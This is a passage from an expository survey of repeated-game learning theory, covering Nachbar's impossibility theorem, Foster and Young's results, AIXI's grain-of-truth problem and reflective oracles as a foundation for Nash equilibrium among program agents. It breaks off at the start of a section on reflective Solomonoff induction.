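The last plan is the best of the four, and no policy in the enlarged class does as well. The grim policies never return to cooperation after a defection, and tit-for-tat never defects first. The ranking stays the same if the rest of the class has a small enough weight. We could add the new plan to the class, but then players would have to allow for opponents who use it, and the best reply might change again.

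### Nachbar's evil twins, 1997 and 2005

Kalai and Lehrer's condition concerns the policies that players actually choose, which depend on their priors. A player with a seemingly broad prior can therefore choose a policy that the opponent's equally broad prior excludes. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) examined whether cautious beliefs are enough to avoid this and found a conflict between predicting well and playing well.

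Nachbar's 1996 draft of the article has an example in Matching Pennies. Each player believes that the other always plays heads, always plays tails or flips a fair coin, and gives some weight to each. None of these three policies is a best reply, because a player who sees a run of heads should start to exploit it. Suppose the prior weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and both players open with heads. Each now expects heads with probability 3/4, so the first player, who wants to match, plays heads again and the second switches to tails. The first player has now seen one of each, is certain that the opponent is flipping a coin, and may as well keep playing heads. The second player has seen only heads and keeps playing tails. From then on the first player loses every round while expecting to win half of them.

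The general theorem is clearest in a later version, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003, published in Econometrica in 2005). It concerns four properties of two classes of policies, one for each player. Each player's class can be thought of as the policies that the opponent considers possible.

- Learnability: whichever policies from the classes the two players use, each player's forecasts of the other's next move become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
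- Caution and symmetry: if a policy is in one class, so are the policies that relabel its moves, for instance by playing heads wherever it plays tails. The other player's class contains its counterparts.
- Purity: for every policy that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only chooses actions to which the original gives more than some fixed positive probability.
- Consistency: for every ε > 0, each player's class contains a policy that comes within ε of a best reply to that player's beliefs, after every history that the player thinks possible.

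These properties cannot all hold for sufficiently impatient players in any game where neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does). They also conflict, however patient the players are, if a player's best reply to any given mixture of the opponent's actions earns more than the player can guarantee with a fixed action. In Matching Pennies, a fixed action guarantees nothing, while the best reply to any mixture earns at least 50 cents on average. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also qualify. The prisoner's dilemma does not, because defection is dominant in a single round.

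The proof gives each policy an "evil twin". Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies uses a deterministic policy s from the class. The evil twin always plays the opposite of what s would play next. This is s with its moves relabelled, so by caution and symmetry it is in the second player's class. By learnability, a first player who uses s against the twin eventually predicts the twin's moves, and so expects to lose round after round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who is sure of losing the next seven rounds can expect at most 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78 dollars in total, even if they win every later round. Flipping a fair coin in every round is worth 5 dollars against any opponent. So s is not a best reply after this history, and the first player's beliefs do not rule the history out. Since s could be any deterministic policy in the class, no such policy is consistent with those beliefs.

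Randomising does not help, because a player who is willing to randomise between two actions must expect the same payoff from both, so a deterministic policy that always picks one of them is also a best reply. By purity the class contains such a policy, and the evil twin has already excluded it. For approximate best replies, the 2005 proof shows that if the randomising policy is within ε of optimal, the deterministic one is within ε/((1 − δ)ξ), where δ is the discount factor and ξ is the fixed probability in the purity condition. With δ = 0.9 and ξ = 1/2, this bound is 20ε, which still shrinks to zero with ε.

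The class of computable policies is learnable because there are only countably many programs, so a prior can give positive weight to every computable policy. Relabelling a program's output takes only a few more lines of code, so the class is also cautious and symmetric. In a two-action game, a program can also remove another program's coin flips by estimating the probabilities and choosing an action whose probability is above 1/3. Consistency must therefore fail, which means that no program computes a near-best reply to such a prior. Nachbar traces this to the prior itself. No program can list every computable policy using only programs that always produce an output, so a player who is a Turing machine cannot update such beliefs properly.

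A player with a narrower prior can compute a near-best reply, but that reply is more complicated than any strategy the prior covers. If the prior is expanded to include it, the new best reply is more complicated again, much as each stronger halting oracle in the earlier example left out the players who used it. Nachbar compares this to a situation where each player is certain that they are more sophisticated than their opponent. The statistician Philip Dawid had made the related point in 1985 that a forecaster who allows for a broad enough set of processes ends up with a forecasting rule more complex than any of them.

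Nachbar's theorem still allows rational players to predict each other, as they do in any Nash equilibrium, where each player's class can contain only the other's actual policy. In his view, the theorem shows that caution alone cannot explain how players reach equilibrium, because their beliefs must already be partly coordinated before the game starts. He would rather keep learnability and consistency than the other two properties. Those two do look open to challenge, since they take no account of payoffs, and a sensible player might ignore some relabelled policies that nobody would have a reason to use. Nachbar accepts this possibility but offers no theory of which policies a prudent player may ignore. The grim-trigger class, for example, leaves out the relabelled grim trigger, which defects in the first round and then cooperates for ever, whatever the opponent does.

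### Foster and Young's uncertain payoffs, 2001

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether players with cleverly chosen beliefs could learn to predict each other. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, ruled this out for a different kind of game, in which players do not know each other's payoffs. Their theorem covers every prior, and every learning rule that uses only observed actions.

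The setting is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every Nash equilibrium uses all the actions, such as Matching Pennies. Before play begins, chance adds a small random amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution on an interval of width λ. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs. The players then repeat the game forever with the same payoffs. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of their forecasts goes to zero, which allows occasional mistakes. If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

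The argument is short for players who care only about the current round. Suppose both predict well. If either were certain to choose a particular action, the other would be too, and the contradiction from Matching Pennies would return. So both must randomise, which a player does only when two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If matching on heads is worth 1.01 dollars to the first player and matching on tails is worth 1 dollar, that player randomises only when they forecast heads with probability exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. But a player's forecast depends only on their prior and the history so far, and there are only countably many finite histories, so a given prior produces only countably many forecasts. The payoffs come from a continuum, so the probability that they fit any of those forecasts exactly is zero. James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted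 players cannot learn a mixed equilibrium.

Patient players are a harder case because they might settle into a predictable pattern of threats and rewards, which Foster and Young rule out in three steps.

1. If both players predict well with positive probability, there must be some history after which both are very likely to predict well for m rounds in a row, for any m we choose.

2. Either player can secure roughly zero by flipping a coin each round, and one player's gains are nearly the other's losses. Since both forecast accurately, neither can expect much more than zero. But if one of them were almost certain to choose a particular action, the other could win that round and flip coins afterwards, which would be worth noticeably more than zero. So both must randomise in each of the m rounds.

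3. A player who randomises throughout must be indifferent between playing heads m times and playing tails m times. If we raise the player's payoffs for heads by an amount w, the advantage of heads increases strictly with w when m is large. It can therefore equal zero for at most one value of w, and a random draw hits that value with probability zero.

Foster and Young concluded that in some situations, perfectly rational agents cannot, even in principle, learn to predict each other from their actions. They limited this claim to the players. An outside observer may still find that the long-run frequencies of play match a Nash equilibrium.

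How much this matters depends on what a forecast is supposed to predict. Suppose a player forecasts that the opponent will play heads with probability 1/2, which is correct on average over all the payoffs the opponent might have. If the actual opponent's payoffs lead it to play heads for certain, the forecast is badly wrong by the theorem's standard. John Harsanyi argued in 1973 that mixed equilibria arise from definite choices that look random to someone who does not know the other player's payoffs. Nachbar notes that learning is compatible with Harsanyi's picture if players only have to predict the rule that links payoffs to policies. The theorem is still an obstacle for anyone who wants players to learn what their actual opponent will do. Its proof also relies on exact optimisation, since a player who tolerates a small loss can randomise without being perfectly indifferent.

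### Players who change their minds

One way around these results is to require less of the players. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player assumes that the opponent draws from a fixed mixture of actions and responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. The players are Bayesian, but their belief is wrong because both react to history. In Matching Pennies the frequencies still converge to one half each. Nachbar warns that in some larger games the frequencies never converge, and play cycles in a pattern that an outsider can easily see but the players never notice.

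Two years after proving their impossibility theorem, Foster and Young replaced Bayesian updating with hypothesis testing in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Each player holds a hypothesis about the opponents' policies, tests it often against their recent actions and adopts a new one when it fails. At every point, players' policies are within ε of a best reply to their current hypotheses. Foster and Young proved that play is then close to an equilibrium of the repeated game most of the time. Players can recover from a bad start because they may adopt new hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian can never come to believe a hypothesis with prior probability zero. However, they never settle permanently, since a correct hypothesis will occasionally fail a test by chance. They also lack the consistency over time that makes Bayesian reasoning attractive, so the model is an alternative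 to Kalai and Lehrer's programme rather than a completion of it.

### Hutter's question about AIXI, 2009

Researchers in artificial intelligence came to the same problem from the theory of a single agent. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that knows nothing in advance about its surroundings. In each round it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the environments that a program could simulate, including ones that behave randomly. It weights each environment ν by 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so an environment that needs ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI's forecasts come from the mixture

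ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν,

and it chooses the actions that maximise expected future reward under ξ.

AIXI treats another player as part of the environment, along with the rules of the game. If the rules and the other player's policy are both computable, a single program can simulate the two together, so the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses and AIXI has a grain of truth. But AIXI is not computable, because computing ξ would require knowing which programs halt. When two AIXIs play each other, each therefore faces an environment that is not among its hypotheses. Kalai and Lehrer's guarantee no longer applies, although this does not prove that the two would fail to predict each other.

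Leike and colleagues trace the search for a large class of policies with a grain of truth to question 5j in Hutter (2009), *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues credit the problem itself to Kalai and Lehrer in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The version for AIXI is harder in one respect because the agent has to learn the game as well as the other players' policies.

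Wyeth and colleagues also describe two answers that meet the wording of the problem but are of little use. A class that contains only the policies of one Nash equilibrium has a grain of truth, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all policies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight. A useful class must lie between these extremes. It should contain at least the computable policies, and must contain the best replies to priors over the class, which no ordinary program can compute in Matching Pennies. Adding AIXI to its own list of hypotheses is not enough, because the best reply to the longer list may again lie outside it.

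## Reflective oracles and Nash equilibrium, 2015

Reflective oracles, which removed the contradiction that arises when agents predict each other, grew out of work in logic. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a formal language can describe the probabilities of its own sentences almost perfectly, although it cannot describe their truth. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano then extended the idea to programs and games.

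### Sentences about their own probability

A truth predicate is a formula True('φ') that holds exactly when the sentence φ is true. Alfred Tarski published a theorem in 1936 showing that no sufficiently expressive language contains its own truth predicate. If one did, it would also contain a sentence G equivalent to True('¬G'), and G would be true exactly when it was false. One standard response is a tower of languages, each with a truth predicate for the one below, much like the sequence of ever stronger halting oracles. Another is to leave sentences like G undefined. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the four researchers' objection that this also leaves a great many sentences of interest undefined.

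*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ) and adds a symbol for P to the language. Ideally, the sentence "P('φ') lies between a and b" would have probability 1 exactly when P(φ) does lie between a and b. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why this is impossible. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is below 1, then "P('G') < 1" has probability 1, and so does G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, then "P('G') < 1" also has probability 1, so P(G) must be below 1, which is again a contradiction.

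The researchers therefore kept only one direction. For all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P('φ') < b") = 1.

Let G be equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, the language would assign probability 1 to that fact, so G would have probability 0. By the same reasoning, G would have probability 1 if P(G) were below 0.3. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3. This causes no contradiction, because the weaker rule does not require the language to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is exactly 0.3. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, describes the result as a 30 per cent chance that the probability is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is a tiny bit over. The language still assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) exceeds 0.2999.

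This language can satisfy the rule, but the *Walkthrough* notes that a contradiction follows if P gives probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflective consistency. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, extends this result to any positive probability, for a version of the rule stated inside the language. Game-playing agents don't need P to give that statement positive probability, since they only have to compare the values of their actions. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Fallenstein had already sketched agents that use P to make these comparisons and end up in a Nash equilibrium.

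In *Topological truth predicates*, Fallenstein (2014) developed the sketch in the language of set theory, naming Christiano's rule and the mixed policies of game theory as the two inspirations. Christiano replied that few people could follow it in that form. He recalled a version with Turing machines that he had discussed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Taylor a month later. Fallenstein took up the Turing machine version. Fallenstein and colleagues presented the resulting oracles as a foundation for game theory in artificial intelligence in a five-page paper, published in the proceedings of a logic workshop held in Taipei in October 2015.

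### The definition

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine that can flip coins with any rational probability of heads and query an oracle whose answers may be random. Each query is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The question is roughly whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The answer O(M, p) is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

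Let P(M = 1) be the probability that M outputs 1 when M's own questions go to this same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues define O as reflective if it meets two conditions for every p and every machine M that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1:

- if P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with probability 1;
- if P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1.

The oracle may answer at random only when P(M = 1) is exactly p, in which case it may return 1 with any probability, including 0 and 1.

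A machine can find P(M = 1) to any desired precision by asking the oracle enough questions. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle answers 0, 1, 0 and 0 for the thresholds 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, which places the probability between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each further question halves the interval. The search still works when the oracle answers randomly, because this happens only when the true probability equals the threshold, which is an endpoint of both halves.

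Different calls to the oracle are independent, even when the question is the same. If repeating a question always gave the same answer, and one player of Matching Pennies chose a move by asking the oracle, the other player could ask the same question, learn the move and win every time. With independent calls, the other player can learn only the probability of each move. Predicting an opponent here means knowing these probabilities exactly, which is less than Binmore's machines had to predict.

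### The liar machine

Fallenstein and colleagues test the definition on a program that asks the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer:

M = 1 − O(M, p).

Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and there are three cases.

If 1 − x > p, the first condition requires x = 1. But then 1 − x = 0, which is not greater than p. If 1 − x < p, the second condition requires x = 0, and then 1 − x = 1, which is not less than p. The only possibility left is 1 − x = p, so

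x = 1 − p.

At p = 1/2, the oracle must return each answer half the time, and so M outputs each value equally often. At p = 1/3, the oracle must return 1 with probability 2/3, and M outputs 1 with probability 1/3. This matches the sentence "P('G') < p", whose probability is p. The oracle also resolves the problem posed by the program D from the earlier diagonal argument. If D queries the oracle on whether its own probability of heads exceeds 1/2 and does the opposite, D is a liar machine and plays heads half the time.

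A program can sometimes detect that the oracle is randomising. Let M′ query the oracle on (M′, 1/2) twice, and output 1 if both answers are 0 and 0 otherwise. Then P(M′ = 1) = (1 − x)², and the same three cases force (1 − x)² = 1/2, or x ≈ 0.293. If the answers differ, the oracle must be randomising, so the probability that M′ outputs 1 must be exactly 1/2. This inference is correct, and the oracle's probabilities already account for M′ outputting 0 when the answers differ.

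### Why a reflective oracle exists

A liar machine involves only one question, but a full oracle must answer infinitely many about machines that can query it about each other. These answers must all be consistent at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, using the kind of fixed-point theorem that game theorists use to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

A graph can show the idea when there is only one question. For the liar machine with p = 1/3, let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, and let f(x) be the set of answer probabilities that would be correct when the machine runs with that oracle. If x is below 2/3, the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/3, so f(x) contains only 1, and if x is above 2/3, f(x) contains only 0. The oracle is consistent if x belongs to f(x). This can only happen at x = 2/3, so whether a consistent oracle exists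 depends on which answers the oracle may give there.

| Rule at equality | f(2/3) | Is some x in f(x)? |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | {1} | No |
| Always flip a fair coin | {1/2} | No |
| Answer 0 or 1, never at random | {0, 1} | No |
| Use any probability | the whole interval [0, 1] | Yes, x = 2/3 |

The same kind of jump made a correct forecast impossible in Morgenstern's example of Holmes and Moriarty. A reflective oracle can randomize at the jump, which fills the gap in the graph with a vertical line. That line must cross the diagonal, where the forecast probability equals the actual one.

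Shizuo Kakutani's theorem extends this to many dimensions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Let A be a non-empty, convex and compact set, and let f assign to each point of A a non-empty, convex set of points of A. Suppose f also has a closed graph, meaning that if xₙ converges to x, and yₙ in f(xₙ) converges to y, then y is in f(x). Then some point x in A belongs to f(x). In the table, always answering 1 and always flipping a fair coin both violate the closed-graph condition, while the rule that allows only 0 and 1 violates convexity. Ky Fan proved in 1952 that the theorem also holds in the infinite-dimensional spaces needed here.

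For the full oracle, a point of A is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. For every question, the list contains a number query(M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1. For every machine M, it contains a number eval(M), which represents the probability that M outputs 1. A partly finished computation also counts as a machine, so after one step M becomes another machine with its own eval number in the list.

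The map f takes a list and returns all the lists that satisfy these rules, where query and eval are the old numbers and query′ and eval′ the new ones:

- If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1. If eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0. If eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be anything from 0 to 1.
- If M has halted with output 0 or 1, then eval′(M) is that output. (Any other output leaves eval′(M) free.)
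- If M's next step is an ordinary one that leads to N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin that leads to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
- If M asks the question (K, q), and a 1 leads to N and a 0 to N′, then eval′(M) is the same kind of average, with query(K, q) in place of r.

The set A is a product of closed intervals, so it is convex and compact. The rules either fix each new number at a single value or let it take any value in [0, 1], so f always returns a non-empty convex set.

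To check that the graph is closed, suppose that a sequence of lists converges, and that so does a sequence of lists obtained from them by f. The rules for eval′ survive in the limit because averages are continuous. For query′, suppose that eval(M) > p in the limit. Then eval(M) > p for all lists far enough along the sequence, so query′(M, p) = 1 for all of those, and it is 1 in the limit as well. The case eval(M) < p is the same with 0 in place of 1. If eval(M) = p in the limit, the answers might have converged to any number, and the rule at equality allows all of them. (Looking only at sequences is enough because there are countably many machines and questions, a detail that Cole Wyeth raised in a comment on Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*.)

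So f has a fixed point, a list that obeys the rules with its own numbers on both sides. The oracle answers with the probabilities query(M, p) from this list. It remains to show that eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1. Since eval(M) is an average over M's possible next states, following the computation for T steps shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps. In the same way, 1 − eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. If M halts with probability 1, the sum of these two probabilities approaches 1 as T grows, so eval(M) must equal the probability that M outputs 1. The rules for query then become the two conditions in the definition.

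The same proof gives a stronger result. One can fix the oracle's answers to any set of questions arbitrarily and still find an oracle that is reflective on all other questions.

### Machines that might never halt

The proof uses the numbers eval(M) because the true probability P(M = 1) can jump. Suppose a machine keeps asking the same question until the answer is 1, and then outputs 1. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x > 0, the machine is certain to output 1 sooner or later. If x = 0, it never halts. So P(M = 1) falls from 1 to 0 at x = 0. At a fixed point, the rules require only that

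eval(M) = x + (1 − x)·eval(M).

This gives eval(M) = 1 if x is positive and, as before, allows any value at the jump, x = 0.

For machines that may run forever, the proof yields P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0). The first condition in the definition stays the same, and the second now requires that O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1 if P(M = 0) > 1 − p. For machines that halt, this is equivalent to the original. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. Between the two, the oracle built in the proof behaves as though the remaining 0.2 were divided between the outputs in some fixed way. If eval(M) is 0.42, for instance, it answers 1 below 0.42 and 0 above.

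The oracle cannot simply report that a machine runs for ever because, as Fallenstein points out, a program could then query the oracle about whether it will loop, and loop only if the answer was no. A reflective oracle is therefore not a halting oracle for the machines that use it. The modified condition matters for agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses come from arbitrary programs, many of which stop producing output.

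### An agent that asks one question

Fallenstein and colleagues next use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory computes an option's expected utility using outcome probabilities that depend on what the option would cause, not on what choosing it merely indicates about the world.

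Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. A program W(a) simulates the world if the agent takes action a, and u gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1. The world may contain other agents who are reasoning about this one, so simulating it many times and averaging the results could lead back to the endless simulation. The agent instead writes down a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2

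and otherwise outputs 0. Adding 1 and halving keeps this number between 0 and 1. On average, it is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle the single question (E, 1/2) and takes the action that it returns:

A = O(E, 1/2).

In the simplest case, action 0 earns $20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns $15, with utility 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions were equally good, E would output 1 with probability 1/2, and either answer would be optimal. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the next, and so on.

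The agent makes one call to the oracle and halts without running E, so other programs can safely run the agent in their own simulations.

### Nash equilibrium from the oracle's answers

When n of these agents share a world, a program F takes their actions a₁, …, aₙ and returns an outcome, and agent i has a utility function uᵢ. Agent i's machine Eᵢ compares the two actions open to agent i, and finds the other agents' actions by running their programs. Those programs refer to machines that refer back to agent i, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. Every Eᵢ halts if F does, because each agent it runs makes only one oracle call.

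Let sᵢ be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to agent i, and therefore the probability that agent i takes action 1. These probabilities are the players' policies in an ordinary one-round game where player i's payoff is the expected value of uᵢ. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the policies are a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the questions (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).

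For the proof, let Gᵢ be the amount that player i gains on average by taking action 1 instead of action 0, when the others use their probabilities sⱼ. Then

P(Eᵢ = 1) = (1 + Gᵢ)/2,

which is above 1/2 when Gᵢ is positive and below 1/2 when Gᵢ is negative. So the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2) exactly when

- sᵢ = 1 if Gᵢ > 0, and
- sᵢ = 0 if Gᵢ < 0.

These are also the conditions for sᵢ to be a best reply, since a best reply can mix two actions only if they are equally good. The policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when the conditions hold for every player. The players' actions are independent, as a Nash equilibrium requires, because the oracle calls are independent.

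The proof is short because it relies on the existence theorem and the choice of E, and one may wonder whether the oracle already contains the equilibrium it is supposed to explain. Since a reflective oracle exists, every such game has an equilibrium. Conversely, take any Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are fixed rational numbers. We can set the oracle's answers to the n questions to match that equilibrium, and use the stronger existence theorem to make the oracle reflective on all other questions. Every equilibrium of the game is therefore the behaviour of these agents under some reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the choice among them "gets outsourced to the oracle", as Fallenstein conceded in the discussion of the 2014 post.

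Fallenstein also confirmed there that such agents defect in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but did not recommend defecting. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, so Gᵢ favours defection for every value of sⱼ. The agents defect even if they run identical programs, because each E holds the other agent's probability fixed while comparing the two actions. The self-recognising program described earlier, which played heads only with its own copy, relied on reasoning that these agents do not use.

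### An asymmetric Matching Pennies

In ordinary Matching Pennies, both players must choose heads with probability 1/2, so the oracle only has to flip fair coins. With a small change to the payoffs, it has to flip a biased coin. Let player 1 get 1 if both play heads, 1/2 if both play tails and 0 if the pennies differ. Player 2 gets 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Heads is action 1, and s₁ and s₂ are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads.

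Player 1 earns s₂ on average by playing heads and (1 − s₂)/2 by playing tails. Player 2 earns 1 − s₁ by playing heads and s₁ by playing tails. The two machines therefore output 1 with probabilities

P(E₁ = 1) = (s₂ − (1 − s₂)/2 + 1)/2 = (1 + 3s₂)/4,

P(E₂ = 1) = ((1 − s₁) − s₁ + 1)/2 = 1 − s₁.

Suppose s₂ > 1/3. Then P(E₁ = 1) > 1/2, so the oracle must return heads to player 1, and s₁ = 1. This makes P(E₂ = 1) = 0, so the oracle must return tails to player 2, and s₂ = 0, which contradicts s₂ > 1/3. If instead s₂ < 1/3, the oracle must return tails to player 1 and therefore heads to player 2, so s₂ = 1, again a contradiction. So s₂ = 1/3. Since this is neither 0 nor 1, the oracle must randomise for player 2, which it may do only if P(E₂ = 1) = 1/2. Hence s₁ = 1/2.

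With these probabilities, both machines output 1 half the time, so both players are indifferent. An oracle that flipped a fair coin for each player would not be reflective, because s₂ = 1/2 makes P(E₁ = 1) = 0.625, and player 1 should then play heads every time.

Oddly, player 2's probability of heads depends only on player 1's payoffs. If player 1's reward for two tails rises from 1/2 to 1, the oracle's answer to player 2 must change from 1/3 to 1/2, even though player 2's payoffs stay the same. This is a familiar feature of mixed equilibria, and it led to the earlier objection that an indifferent player has no reason to choose the right probability. Here the oracle supplies the probabilities, so the players don't have to choose them. Both agents follow the same rule, "ask and obey", and the oracle's probabilities are the only ones under which obeying is optimal for both.

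### From equilibria back to oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues also go in the opposite direction, from games to oracles. Suppose that n questions (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ) form a closed set, meaning that their machines ask the oracle only questions in the set, and that no machine asks more than B questions in a run. Then there is a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, whose Nash equilibria give reflective answers to all n questions.

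The game has a main player for each question, and the probability sᵢ that this player takes action 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Action 0 always pays pᵢ. Action 1 should pay P(Mᵢ = 1), so that the player must take action 1 if P(Mᵢ = 1) > pᵢ and action 0 if P(Mᵢ = 1) < pᵢ. But P(Mᵢ = 1) depends on the oracle's answers, possibly including the answer that the main player represents. If the payoff used the main player's own action, the player would consider how its choice changes the payoff. In the liar machine's game, action 1 would then pay nothing, so the player would always choose action 0, which is the wrong answer for any p below 1.

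Each main player has B copies, whose actions represent up to B independent oracle calls. Each copy must play 1 with the same probability as its main player, and an auxiliary player enforces this through a variant of Matching Pennies. The copy gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches the auxiliary's. The auxiliary gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches the main player's and differs from the copy's.

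Let s and c be the probabilities with which the main player and the copy play 1. The auxiliary expects (1 − s)c from playing 0 and s(1 − c) from playing 1, a difference of c − s. If c were greater than s, the auxiliary would play 0 and the copy would match it, so c would be 0, a contradiction. If c were less than s, both would play 1, so c would be 1, also a contradiction. So c = s in every equilibrium. With n main players, nB copies and nB auxiliaries, the game has n(2B + 1) players.

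For the liar machine M = 1 − O(M, p), both n and B are 1, so there are three players. The main player gets p for action 0. For action 1 it gets 1 if the copy plays 0 and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1 − c. Since c = s, the only equilibrium has 1 − s = p, as before. The machine M′, which makes the same oracle call twice, needs five players. The main player gets 1 for action 1 only if both copies play 0, so (1 − s)² = 1/2 and s ≈ 0.293 again.

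For a finite closed set of questions, a procedure that finds Nash equilibria also finds the oracle's answers, and the infinite-dimensional theorem is unnecessary. A full reflective oracle covers infinitely many machines with no common limit on their questions, and the fixed-point proof does not show how to find its answers. Wyeth and colleagues note that some but not all reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them with guesses that converge.

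### Choices that survive being predicted

Philosophers had reached a similar condition by studying a single agent whose choice is evidence about the world. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits Richard Jeffrey with introducing an equilibrium concept, called ratifiability, into the theory of individual decision. In Wolfgang Schwarz's summary, an option is ratifiable if it maximises expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it.

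Fallenstein and colleagues apply ratifiability to Matching Pennies between accurate predictors. For the first player, choosing heads is evidence that the second will play tails, so heads is not ratifiable, and neither is tails, for the same reason. Flipping a fair coin is ratifiable, because the second player cannot exploit knowing that the first will flip a coin. They call the reflection conditions "similar to self-ratification", which seems right, though ratifiability is a test that an agent applies to its own options, while the reflection conditions apply to all the oracle's answers together.

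Schwarz mentions that rules based on ratifiability often give no answer in the cases they are meant to settle, since there may be no ratifiable option. A reflective oracle always gives an answer. Suppose a machine predicts an agent's choice between two boxes by running the agent's program, and puts a dollar in the box it predicts the agent won't take. If the agent takes box 1 with probability x, box 1 is worth 1 − x and box 0 is worth x, so E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The oracle must set x = 1/2, and the agent gets the dollar half the time.

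This works because the machine calls the oracle separately when it runs the agent's program, and may get a different answer from the one the agent gets. A predictor that could foresee the oracle's answer to the agent would leave the agent with nothing, however the agent randomised. Reflective oracles describe worlds where no program can foresee a random answer that another program has yet to receive, so they do not make such a predictor consistent with an agent who tries to outwit it.

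### Players as ordinary parts of the world

Fallenstein and colleagues present this as a foundation for game theory in which players need no special status. An agent begins with a program for the whole world. That world might be a grid of cells evolving by simple probabilistic laws, with other agents as patterns in the grid. The agent's question to the oracle has the same form whether or not the world contains other agents. Mixed policies need no separate assumption either, because the randomness comes from the oracle.

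The claim is persuasive about the other players, but the deciding agent is still a special object in its own model. To compare its actions, it needs the program W(a), which replaces the output of its decision-making with a and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. Someone has to specify where in the grid that output is. The 2014 post made a more cautious claim than the later paper, saying only that players would not have to be as special as they are in classical game theory.

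The laws of the world must also include the oracle, because the agents consult it and are part of that world. F may contain uncertainty about physics, but in the equilibrium theorem every agent has the same F, which contains the programs of all the others. The agents therefore know their opponents' policies before the game begins and, unlike Kalai and Lehrer's players, don't have to learn them.

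## A class of policies that contains its own best replies, 2015–2016

The agents in the equilibrium theorem have one another's programs from the start. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) studied agents that have to learn what kind of world they are in. They gave reflective oracles to AIXI and to Solomonoff induction, the forecasting method on which AIXI is based.

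Solomonoff induction predicts an infinite sequence of bits. Its hypotheses are all the programs that output such a sequence, weighted by length as in AIXI, and it forecasts the next bit by taking the weighted average of their predictions.

### Forecasting a world that contains the forecaster

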